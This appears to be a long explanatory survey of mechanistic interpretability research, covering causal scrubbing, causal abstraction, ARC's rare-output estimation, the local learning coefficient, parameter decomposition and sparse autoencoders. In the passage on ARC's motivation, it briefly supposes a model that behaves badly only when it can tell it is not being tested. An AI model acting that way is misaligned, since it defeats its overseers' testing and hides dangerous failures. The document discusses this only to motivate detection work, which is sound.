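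If two features always occur together in the data, an explanation based on one permits exactly the same swaps as an explanation based on the other, so causal scrubbing can't tell them apart, even when each input is checked. A strong but imperfect correlation also makes a mistake hard to see. The opening-bracket check that Redwood initially missed was an example.

Swaps can also give a model information that it never had. Redwood's example is a game in which a model must guess one digit of a scrambled number, a task at which it can do no better than chance:

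| Mode | Right guess | Wrong guess | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 points | −1 point | 0 points |
| Hard | 10 points | −20 points | 0 points |

The model sensibly guesses in easy mode and answers "I don't know" in hard mode. If the modes are equally common, it averages 0.25 points. Now suppose someone proposes the false explanation that the model outputs the right answer in hard mode. For a hard question whose answer is 1, causal scrubbing will half the time choose an easy question on which the model happened to guess 1. The scrubbed model therefore gets half of the hard questions right and scores zero on the rest, for an average of 5 points. Across both modes it averages about 2.6 points, more than ten times the original score.

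A subtler version of this problem arose in the bracket experiments. When Redwood researchers made one claim more specific, the score should have fallen, but it rose from 77% to 84%. The added detail let the software draw several inputs separately where it had previously drawn one. Mixing these inputs weakened misleading signals that would have stayed strong if they had come from the same input. The researchers concluded that the improvement was unjustified.

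Redwood proposed to deal with such cases by letting a critic add detail to an explanation. If the added detail changes the score a lot, the original explanation left out something important. In the bracket experiment, the critic could require those inputs to be sampled together, which would return the score to 77%. Redwood could not make this work in general, because a critic may want to divide the model into parts that don't fit the original graph. The gap is serious for one of the method's intended uses, automated search for high-scoring explanations, because the search would find false explanations with inflated scores as readily as true ones.

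Causal scrubbing swaps activations only when the values in the interpretation match exactly, so it handles continuous quantities badly. It also can't test a claim if the data contain no second input with the required property.

### Causal abstraction

Researchers at Stanford had been working on a closely related idea, causal abstraction, since 2020. Under this approach, a simple algorithm counts as a faithful account of a network if changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes how the group first applied an early version to language models that classify whether one sentence follows from another. They later extended it to images and more complex sentences.

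The basic experiment is an interchange intervention, which makes a swap in both the network and the algorithm. In Redwood's three-number example, the answer for (5, 0, 7) is "true" only because the first number exceeds 3. A researcher could replace A's activation with its activation on (1, 9, 2). Both of the algorithm's checks then fail, and its answer changes to "false". The explanation passes if the network's answer changes too.

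Causal scrubbing never makes this swap, because A's check succeeds on one input and fails on the other. It only makes swaps that should leave the behaviour intact, and it never compares the network's answers with those of the proposed algorithm. Causal abstraction therefore tests both whether a part has its supposed effect and whether irrelevant changes leave the behaviour intact.

A reader asked Redwood why it didn't also test for expected changes. A member of the team replied that such swaps might put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so a correct explanation could fail the test. The concern is partly justified, since in the example A's activation corresponds to a first number of 1 while the rest of the network is processing a 5. But causal scrubbing also combines activations from unrelated inputs, so it only reduces the problem.

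At least one early Stanford paper scored an explanation by finding the largest set of inputs on which the algorithm matched the network perfectly, while Redwood averaged the loss over all inputs. The Stanford group initially changed one part at a time. It later allowed several changes at once, which brought its method closer to Redwood's, but causal scrubbing still differs in giving separate inputs to each path. A researcher who compared the two methods in detail found cases in which they gave different results for the same explanation but couldn't say how common or serious these cases were.

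Critics suspected that Redwood had unknowingly reinvented the Stanford method. Redwood's team answered that they knew the work well and considered theirs importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it. With both methods, researchers still have to think of the right explanation to test. The Stanford group also tried the reverse, training a network to respond to swaps as a chosen algorithm would. This gives researchers a network they can understand, but it doesn't explain one that somebody else has already trained.

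### "Is" or "was"

The bracket task and the indirect object task both have short solutions that a person could write down in advance. In a study that Redwood never published, Greenblatt chose a behaviour without such a solution and tried to find out how small language models predict whether "is" or "was" is more likely to come next. The only public account is in Shlegeris and Greenblatt's podcast.

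Greenblatt picked this choice because it accounts for a relatively large share of a small model's loss. Any clue that helps to separate present from past can affect it, including dates, names, other verbs and the style of the text. His custom code for splitting a model's output into terms turned the preference for one word over the other into a sum:

preference for "was" = effects of single words + effects of pairs + effects of triples + …

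A single word such as "yesterday" might favour "was", and a pair of words might correct for their separate effects. A text of 20 words contains 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 15,504 groups of five, which is why the later terms needed so much computing power. The method worked best on custom models whose calculations used only polynomials, which are easier to expand into such a sum. Greenblatt also read a lot of ordinary web text, looking for patterns in what shifted the models' predictions.

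He found many small rules and no clear way to summarise them. Some gave a word more weight if it had a capital letter, and others subtracted part of that effect. Pairs and triples added further adjustments, and the neuron blocks added calculations he couldn't describe neatly. He saw no obvious way to reproduce the statistics the model used except by training another machine learning model.

Greenblatt concluded that interpretability researchers often choose behaviours that are easy to explain, then divide the model in ways that bring out the parts they can understand. An intervention may show convincingly that a mechanism contributes to a behaviour, but the researcher may never measure how much it contributes. The mechanism could be one of many, and not the most important.

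Shlegeris offers an explanation for the mess. Biologists can treat a protein as a unit because its parts interact far more with one another than with the rest of the cell. He doubts that a neural network's activations form groups like this. If they don't, any description simpler than the network's own arithmetic will lose a lot of information.

The study is weak evidence by itself. Greenblatt has published no scores, examples or code, and he was recalling work from about three years earlier, some of which he said he had forgotten. He thinks larger models mostly don't make the problem easier, though they do in some respects. He also doubts that he divided the models the right way, so a better method might have found more order. But his account fits the published induction results, in which each repair brought in more paths and exceptions.

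### Who uses such tests now

Few researchers adopted causal scrubbing itself. In a later review of the work, Shlegeris still called it the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers, but he noted that it is awkward to program and makes explanations look bad. He also thought the field cared too little about faithfulness and that Redwood had failed to convince many people that a low score was a serious problem. By then he doubted anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and he recommended judging methods by their performance on downstream tasks instead.

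Another commenter thought this too bleak and listed several uses. One was checking published explanations of how small networks do modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock), and the explanations held up quite well. Marius Hobbhahn and Stefan Heimersheim had also used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. All the cases involved toy or very small models.

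The idea has spread further through other tools. Conmy, who led the work on ACDC, says causal scrubbing inspired it, and researchers were still using ACDC in 2026. ACDC searches for a circuit, whereas causal scrubbing tests an explanation a researcher has already proposed. A circuit from ACDC is a weaker kind of explanation because it identifies which connections matter but not what information those connections carry.

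The same concern also led to statistical tests. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) provides formal tests and software for checking whether a published circuit has the properties its discoverers claim it has. For two of the circuits it examined, removing 20% of the connections made little difference to how well they approximated the model. An undated software guide, *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, includes a causal scrubbing script alongside more common methods, so people can at least run the test without writing their own.

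Causal abstraction had a larger following in 2025, equivalent to perhaps 10 to 30 full-time researchers. In *Causal Abstraction* (2025), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues from Stanford and Pr(Ai)²R, a separate research group, extended the theory and proposed it as a foundation for all of mechanistic interpretability.

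## Theory and toy models

Greenblatt doubted that he had divided his models in the right places. Several independent groups use mathematics and toy models to study how to divide a network and what would count as explaining it. A toy model is a network small enough to analyse closely, usually trained on data whose structure the researchers chose. This work needs little computing power, so a small organisation can do it about as well as a frontier lab.

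### How features share neurons

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022), a paper mostly from Redwood, attributes polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, to limited capacity. When a layer has fewer neurons than features, not every feature can have its own neuron, so training has to allocate the available capacity among them.

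In their model, each feature i has a list of numbers, Wᵢ, for how strongly it drives each neuron. The feature's capacity is the fraction of a dimension it gets:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² ÷ Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The sum runs over all features, including i. The top line measures how strongly the layer represents the feature, and the bottom line adds to this the feature's overlap with every other feature.

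Suppose two equally strong features share one neuron, with W₁ = 1 and W₂ = −1. For the first feature, the numerator is (1 × 1)² = 1 and the denominator is (1 × 1)² + (1 × −1)² = 2, so its capacity is one half, as is the second feature's. With two neurons, their weights could be (1, 0) and (0, 1), which don't overlap, and each feature would have a capacity of 1. The capacities in a layer cannot add up to more than the number of neurons.

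Training should put capacity where it reduces the loss most. If two features share space, a little extra capacity must reduce the loss by the same amount for either one, since otherwise moving some from one to the other would lower the loss. A feature has a full dimension to itself if extra capacity would still reduce the loss by more than that amount once the dimension is full, and it has no capacity if even the first bit would reduce the loss by less.

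Scherlis and colleagues worked out exactly when sharing neurons between features helps a small network compute a weighted sum of squared features. Sharing helps only if the features are sparse, meaning usually absent, because two features on the same neuron interfere only when both are present. If a feature takes evenly spread random values when present, their formulas imply that sharing never helps once features appear in more than 60% of inputs.

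With six features, three neurons and each feature present in a fifth of inputs, equally important features each get half a dimension of capacity. A feature less than about 0.36 times as important as the others should get no capacity, and one more than about 1.8 times as important should get a full dimension. Between those thresholds, the feature should share dimensions with others. Small networks trained with several kinds of neuron showed the same general pattern.

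How badly features mix depends on the network's design. In an earlier toy model from Anthropic, which compresses a list of numbers and restores it, features often formed pairs that shared one dimension, so a researcher who found the right directions could describe each one with just two features. In Redwood's model, all the features that shared space formed one large group, and no choice of directions would separate them into pairs.

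These experiments used at most six features, in three or five dimensions. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so nobody can calculate their capacities in the same way. Limited capacity is also not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) cites a 2024 result that random starting weights can produce them even when a network has room for every feature. The same paper compared the 30% of GPT-2's neurons that were most active for each of the two classes in IMDB, a standard dataset. More than 60% of these neurons were the same for both classes, twice what chance would give, but this overlap doesn't show what caused it.

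### Predicting behaviour without samples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) asks whether someone could predict a network's average or rare behaviour from its weights, without running it on examples. ARC used to call the reasoning behind such a prediction a "heuristic explanation" and now mostly calls it a "mechanistic estimate". It has no precise definition of "mechanistic", but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives a working rule, which is never to assume that unexamined inputs behave like examined ones.

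The essay illustrates the rule by estimating the average score of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion. A number scores 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 480 scores of 1 and 520 of −1. Sampling gives an estimate of −40 ÷ 1,000, or −0.04. A mechanistic estimate assumes that the two scores are equally common and that one number's score reveals nothing about another's. It therefore adds up the 1,000 known scores and counts all the others as zero, which gives −40 ÷ 1.07 billion, or almost exactly zero.

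An estimate like this can be badly wrong if its assumptions are wrong. ARC is betting that whenever an assumption fails, there is a reason that someone could find and add to the calculation.

The safety argument concerns failures too rare to show up in tests. If a model does something catastrophic once in a billion uses, a developer who runs it 10,000 times will almost certainly miss it. A model that behaves badly only when it can rule out being tested is even harder to catch this way.

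Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods on language models with one, two and four layers. Each method had to estimate how often a particular word would be a model's top prediction on random text of a given kind. There were eight kinds, such as Spanish words or fragments of computer code. Wu and Hilton first measured the probabilities with 4.3 billion runs per model and kind of text, then chose words with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

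Two approaches beat plain sampling:

- **Importance sampling** searches for inputs that make the rare word likely, then corrects for how unusual those inputs are.
- **Activation extrapolation** studies the activations on ordinary inputs and works out what rarer ones would look like. ARC's main version splits each of the model's final activations into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of them that produce the word.

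Importance sampling gave the better estimates, but ARC remained more interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the behaviour, which is sometimes infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code designed to be impossible to reverse. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

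Extrapolation assumes that the two parts of an activation are independent. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that ARC's method tends to overestimate rare events, which they attribute mainly to this assumption. Their alternative approaches the rare event in stages and multiplies the probabilities, so five stages with a probability of one in ten each give one in 100,000. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the best earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, ARC's method could do better because it tends to overestimate, so a developer checking for catastrophes might reasonably prefer it.

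### Beating sampling on random networks

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reorganised its research around one measurable goal, outperforming random sampling, as its *Competing with sampling* explains. ARC's clearest success so far is on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output, over random inputs, of networks made only of layers of neurons with random weights.

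The average output of a single neuron can be calculated without running it. Suppose the neuron has two independent inputs, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and weights of 3 and 4. The weighted sum also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the neuron outputs the sum when it is positive and zero otherwise, its average output is 5 ÷ √(2π), or about 2.0.

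The next layer is harder because its inputs no longer follow bell curves or vary independently. ARC's algorithm therefore carries a description of the activations from layer to layer. This description includes their averages and how pairs of them vary together, and can add corrections involving three or four activations at a time. In wide networks, the corrections get smaller at each order, so the algorithm can stop after a few orders.

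The algorithm works better on wider, shallower networks. With 256 neurons per layer, its best versions were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling when the network had two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), and 10 to 100 times more efficient when it had four. When the network had eight, they began to do worse than sampling if they included the fourth-order corrections.

The advantage was larger for rare events. The algorithm estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30%, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs of a four-layer network. Sampling with that many runs would usually find no cases. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and in practice ARC's unoptimised software often takes longer than sampling.

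The method doesn't yet work on trained networks. Training can make particular high-order corrections important, and the algorithm would need to identify which ones to keep. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction and predicts that the next step, updating the estimate as training changes the weights, will be much harder. Wu and colleagues did use their estimates to train a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random one 16 neurons wide. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

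ARC also sought outside help with network depth through a 2026 contest run with AIcrowd, a platform for machine learning competitions. AIcrowd calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard", but the contest used random networks. These were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep in the first phase, and 1,024 wide and 16 deep in the second, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

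### Trained networks with a few hundred weights

Even tiny trained networks can be hard to explain. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, each trained on a simple task. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
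|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

For the smallest network, ARC calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000 from the weights alone, which is very close to the measured rate. ARC judges whether such an explanation is complete by counting, in bits, the coincidences it relies on. One bit is as surprising as correctly guessing a coin toss. Checking the signs of the weights and the sizes of some of them added 14 bits, four comparisons added 4, and two close matches between numbers added 22. ARC thinks the total of 40 is plausibly no more than the amount of selection that training needed to produce the network. An explanation that needed far more bits would be closer to a list of facts about the network than to an understanding of it.

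The 432-weight network has 16 neurons, and ARC worked out roughly what five of them do. One, for example, tracks the largest number seen so far, excluding the latest. Most of the other 11 have dense connections that ARC couldn't untangle. ARC used what it learned to build a 22-neuron network by hand that was 99% accurate, but it couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in its own. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does.

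*A Mike's-Eye View* admits that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case of finding the structure that training adds and using it in an estimate. In *Returning to ARC*, the executive director who rejoined in 2026 gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He gives less than even odds to the riskiest assumption, which is that explaining a behaviour isn't much harder than training a network to produce it. He thinks the work is still worth doing because success would greatly reduce the risk of losing control of AI, and failure might well become clear within 6 to 12 months.

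### Detecting changes during training

Timaeus's main tool for studying training, the local learning coefficient (LLC), measures how freely the weights can change without increasing the loss. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) took the idea from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weight settings give the same behaviour.

Take all the settings near the current weights whose loss is less than ε above the current loss. As ε shrinks, so does the volume V of this region. Leaving out a slowly changing factor, the relationship is:

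V ≈ c × ε^λ

Here c is a constant and λ is the LLC. A low λ means the region shrinks slowly, so the weights have a lot of freedom and the network is simpler than its number of weights suggests.

If a network has one weight, w, and a loss of w², the loss stays below 0.01 when w is between −0.1 and 0.1, a range of 0.2. Lowering the limit 100 times, to 0.0001, makes the range 10 times smaller, 0.02, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the same change reduces the range only from about 0.63 to 0.2, and λ is 1/4. Both networks have one weight, but the second is less sensitive to the weight's exact value.

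For simple statistical models, λ is always half the number of parameters. Neural networks don't follow this rule, as *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) explains, so counting weights is a poor guide to their complexity. Researchers have to estimate λ, and *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) gives the usual formula:

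estimated λ = nβ × (average loss at nearby settings − loss at the current weights)

Here n is the number of training examples, and β sets how strongly the search for nearby settings favours those with a low loss. A researcher also has to decide what counts as nearby, because a search that is too narrow misses part of the region and one that is too wide includes regions that belong to other solutions.

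*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked the LLC while training two small models, one on ordinary text and one on linear regression problems given as examples in the prompt. The language model had two attention layers and about three million weights. The researchers divided training into stages according to changes in the LLC, then examined what the model learned in each. It first learned which words commonly follow each other, then learned longer phrases, and later formed induction heads. The LLC can therefore help show when a model is reorganising itself, but researchers still need other methods to find out what has changed.

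*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) used the LLC as its main tool for tracking a one-layer model as it learned to sort numbers. The model's attention heads came to handle different parts of the number range. Researchers have estimated the LLC accurately in much larger networks, with up to 100 million weights, but those were purely linear networks, for which the correct value is known from theory. This supports the estimation method but doesn't show that changes in the LLC would reveal new structure in a language model of the same size.

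### Models that track hidden states

Simplex starts with the data instead of the network. Its researchers generate sequences from a process with hidden states, work out what an ideal predictor would need to track, and look for that information in a model trained on the sequences.

An invented process shows what the ideal predictor does. It has three hidden states, A, B and C, and produces a letter at each step. The letter matches the current state 80% of the time and is each of the other two 10% of the time. The process then stays in the same state with a probability of 90% or moves to each of the others with a probability of 5%. An observer who sees only the letters can update the probabilities of the three states like this:

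| Moment | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any letter | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| After seeing "A" | 80.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| After the process may have moved | 73.0% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| After then seeing "B" | 37.5% | 55.5% | 6.9% |

The three probabilities always add up to 100%, so each row is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Every sequence of letters leads to a point, and there are 59,049 sequences of ten letters. Plotting all the points shows what the observer could believe. For some processes the plot is a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

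*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) found the predicted geometry in a model trained to predict the next letter, even though its training data included neither the hidden states nor the triangle. The researchers recorded the running sum of activations at every position and looked for a two-dimensional projection that matched the theory. For a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states, the projection closely resembled the predicted fractal. Closer matches went with lower loss.

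The fractal was predicted from theory before anyone looked inside the model, and it is too intricate to appear by luck. A flexible enough search can find patterns in almost any large set of numbers, but this one was restricted to linear maps, which makes a false match much less likely. The experiment doesn't show which attention heads and neurons carry out the updates.

The evidence comes from small models trained on artificial sequences. Repeating the test on ordinary text requires knowing the hidden process that generates it, and nobody can write down the states behind a newspaper or a conversation. Researchers therefore have no complete description of those states to compare with a large language model's activations.

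### Splitting the weights into parts

The researchers who moved from Apollo Research to Goodfire look for structure in a network's weights. Activations show what the network represents on a given input, but the weights determine how it computes. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced their approach, parameter decomposition. The method treats all the weights as one long list of numbers and looks for simpler lists that add up to it. Each of these parts should be as simple to describe as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input.

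The first version selected the parts needed for an input by estimating how much each contributed to the output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced it with a method that uses much less memory. In the other main change, described in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), a second network learns to predict how important each part is. If a part has zero importance for an input, turning it down or off should not change the output.

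In toy models, researchers know which parts they should find. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that parameter decomposition has recovered known mechanisms even when several shared the same neurons or one spread across layers. The method has also found induction heads in a toy model built to have them. But they describe a case in which a wrong answer would meet the basic criteria. In a theoretical design, 64 small circuits, in groups of eight, fit into layers only 21 neurons wide. Merging each group into one part meets the criteria just as well as separating all 64 circuits. The latest version of their method therefore adds a penalty for parts that a network uses often, which favours splitting them.

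The new method also tests parts more severely. Two parts may push the output in opposite directions and cancel out. Removing both then changes nothing, so a simple test would classify both as unnecessary, although removing either one alone would change the output. Checking every combination would take far too long, so the method tries random combinations and also searches for the most damaging one.

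Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. About 28 million of those weights lie outside the table that converts words to numbers and back, which they didn't split. They found about 10,000 parts in use, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each word position. They then measured how well the model predicted text when they turned parts down or off:

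| Parts kept | Loss | Training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Each part at a random strength, no lower than its importance | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss. The loss rises only from 2.71 to 3.02, which lowers the typical probability of the right next word from 6.7% to 4.9%. But the original model reached a loss of 3.02 after 8% of its training, so the parts that seem necessary leave out much of what it learned later. Results that look good when measured by loss can look poor when measured by training progress, as happened with causal scrubbing.

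The deliberate search for a harmful combination of supposedly unimportant parts did more damage. After 20 steps, the altered model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence. After 160 steps, they differed by 25, which means the two sets of predictions had almost nothing in common. The researchers argue that a good decomposition needn't withstand every such attack, but they haven't specified how much it should withstand.

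Many of the parts respond to recognisable kinds of text, and some attention behaviours involve parts that span several heads. The researchers also used what they had learned to edit the model's weights by hand and change how it predicts words for emotions. This is encouraging evidence that some parts are real, but it can't show that the whole list is right, because nobody knows the true parts of a language model trained on ordinary text.

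### From small models to large ones

A toy model can show that something is possible and exactly when it happens. It can also expose a bad method. If a technique merges a toy model's eight known circuits into one, a researcher has no reason to trust what it finds in a model whose circuits are unknown.

Success on a toy model is harder to interpret, because researchers choose toy models that contain the structure they want to study. Scherlis and colleagues chose the features, and Simplex chose the hidden states. A language model learns from text whose structure nobody chose, and it may combine several kinds of structure or have some that no toy model includes.

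ARC's estimates become more accurate as random networks get wider and less accurate as they get deeper, and commercial models are both wider and deeper than anything ARC has tested. Training also changes the weights in ways that ARC's current method can't account for. Even if every result in a small network is correct, there is no formula for predicting how much of it will still hold when width, depth and training all change.

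Researchers can find out whether a theory holds for larger models only by using it to make a prediction about one and checking the result. ARC could estimate how often a trained model will fail and compare the estimate with the failure rate in a very large sample. Timaeus could use the LLC to predict when a new ability will appear. Parameter decomposition has come furthest, since its researchers have scored it on a whole language model, though a model with a trillion weights would be about 15,000 times larger than that one.

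## Sparse features and shared tools

In 2022 Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun tried to split activations with Beren Millidge at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, before they turned to splitting weights. Much of the field followed over the next two years, moving from circuits of attention heads to lists of features. A sparse autoencoder learns a new set of units from the activations to use in place of polysemantic heads and neurons, and researchers hope that each unit will have a single meaning.

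### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild its input, a list of activations from the model under study, using only a few features from a dictionary. Each feature is represented by a list of the same length as the input. The dictionary usually has more features than the input has activations, so features that share neurons can have separate entries.

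Suppose the input is (3, 4) and the dictionary has three features. To encode the input, the autoencoder measures how well it matches each feature by multiplying their corresponding entries and adding the products. It then adds an offset learned in training to each sum and changes any negative result to zero.

| Feature | Its numbers | Match with (3, 4) | Offset | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3 | −4 | 0 |
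| B | (0, 1) | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | −0.5 | 4.5 |

Only C is active. To decode, the autoencoder multiplies each feature by its strength and adds the results, which gives 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6). Training adjusts the features and offsets to reduce a loss with two terms:

loss = squared error of the copy + α × sum of the strengths

The copy is off by 0.3 and 0.4, so the first term is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. If researchers set α to 1, the second term is 4.5 and the loss is 4.75. Features A and B, with strengths of 3 and 4, would copy the input perfectly but give a loss of 7. The second term therefore makes the loss lower with one feature than with two. It also makes the copy slightly too weak, because C at its full strength of 5 would give an exact copy but a loss of 5.

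Many newer autoencoders, known as TopK autoencoders, omit the second term and instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, setting the rest to zero. With either design, researchers don't specify what the features should mean and have to work that out afterwards.

### Early work outside the labs

Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022) describes a test on artificial activations. "Superposition" is the field's term for storing more features than there are neurons. The researchers invented twice as many features as the activations had dimensions and mixed a few at a time to make each activation. The autoencoder recovered almost all of the features, even when its dictionary was up to eight times too large. This slightly surprised the researchers, since an autoencoder could have reproduced the activations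 well using the wrong features, as it did when α was too low.

Results from a small language model looked different from those on artificial data, and the researchers couldn't tell whether they had found the model's real features. They published anyway so that others could start work. Conjecture's code was proprietary, but outside researchers soon repeated the experiment on artificial data and released their own code.

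In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Pythia, a family of models from the nonprofit EleutherAI. The five authors included people from EleutherAI, MATS and Apollo Research. The Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and MATS each supported one author, a cloud company provided computing, and OpenAI gave credits for using its models. The researchers could train an autoencoder in under an hour on a single graphics processor.

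Some features were very specific. One responded only to apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the model's score for a following "s". The features were easier to describe than neurons or the products of older statistical methods, but this advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last. The researchers also returned to Redwood's indirect object task, where they could move the model towards a different name by editing fewer features than they needed with principal component analysis, an older method.

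A few weeks later, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) presented Anthropic's own version for a one-layer model. In 2024, the company scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models.

### Shared models and a public catalogue

EleutherAI began as an online group of volunteers. Besides Pythia, it published the Pile, a large collection of text for training models. Both are widely used in this research. Conjecture trained its small language model on part of the Pile, and Anthropic used the Pile for the one-layer model in its 2023 work. Because Pythia is open, researchers can also train autoencoders on the same text that the model learned from.

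EleutherAI has released autoencoders too. Neuronpedia's *Llama3.1-8B* page has one set from EleutherAI and another from the OpenMOSS group for the same Meta model, so visitors can compare them without running either. Neuronpedia also covers open models from Google, Alibaba and OpenAI. Visitors can look up a feature, see the text that activates it, and change its strength to see how the model's answers change. Another tool uses a method from Anthropic to graph the features behind a particular answer. Neuronpedia's front page has no visitor numbers, so its use at Google DeepMind and Anthropic is still the best evidence of its reach.

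### Describing features automatically

An autoencoder with 100,000 features needs 100,000 descriptions, far more than people can write. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) introduced the usual solution, in which a language model processes passages that strongly activate a neuron or feature and generates a possible description of what they have in common.

A second model, the simulator, uses the description to predict how active the neuron will be at each word of some new text, on a scale from 0 to 10. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, with 1 for a perfect match. The numbers below are invented.

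| Word | Real activation | Predicted from "deadlines" | Predicted from "names of months" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| are | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| due | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| September | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| 1st | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **0.96** | **0.33** |

Scores were often low at first. The first five features in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries scored between −0.11 and 0.57. A description can score well even if it is too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" could still score well, even though it would lead the simulator to predict activity at every "stop".

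*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced EleutherAI's free software for writing and scoring descriptions of features. The software includes several cheaper tests. In detection, a model uses the description to predict which of several passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the words marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. A description that identifies the right words but ignores their context may score well on fuzzing and badly on detection. Another test changes the feature's strength and checks whether the description fits the effect on the output of the model being studied, which helps with features that have no simple trigger.

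The researchers estimated that writing descriptions for a million features would cost $200. Scoring the descriptions can cost much more than writing them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), which used EleutherAI's method on language-specific features, reports spending about $5 to describe 540 features and $45 to score the descriptions.

Transluce described neurons instead of autoencoder features. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model. For each neuron, their system wrote 25 candidate descriptions, scored them on 20 strongly activating passages and 5 random ones, and kept the best. It treated positive and negative activations separately. In one set of candidates, "specific terms related to technical information" scored 0.01,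 while a list of word fragments containing "ab" scored 0.86.

The automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by people. But the system had picked its descriptions for their high scores, and the human writers had no such help, so the small difference doesn't show that the automatic descriptions are better in other ways. Describing every neuron in the model cost about $21,000, at 4.6 cents each. A small nonprofit can afford that, but at the same rate a model with 100 times as many neurons would cost about $2 million to describe.

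Researchers still used these descriptions two years later. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined a neuron that makes the word "John" more likely, both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Transluce's description doesn't mention John, because it covers only what activates the neuron. Far fewer people seem to run Transluce's software themselves. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, its description writer had 12 recent downloads and the matching simulator had 3.

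### What autoencoders lose, and what changes between runs

An autoencoder never copies a model's activations perfectly, and the copies may leave out information the model uses. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with an autoencoder's copies, the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) rose from 25 to 40. This means the typical probability it gave the correct next word fell from 4% to 2.5%.

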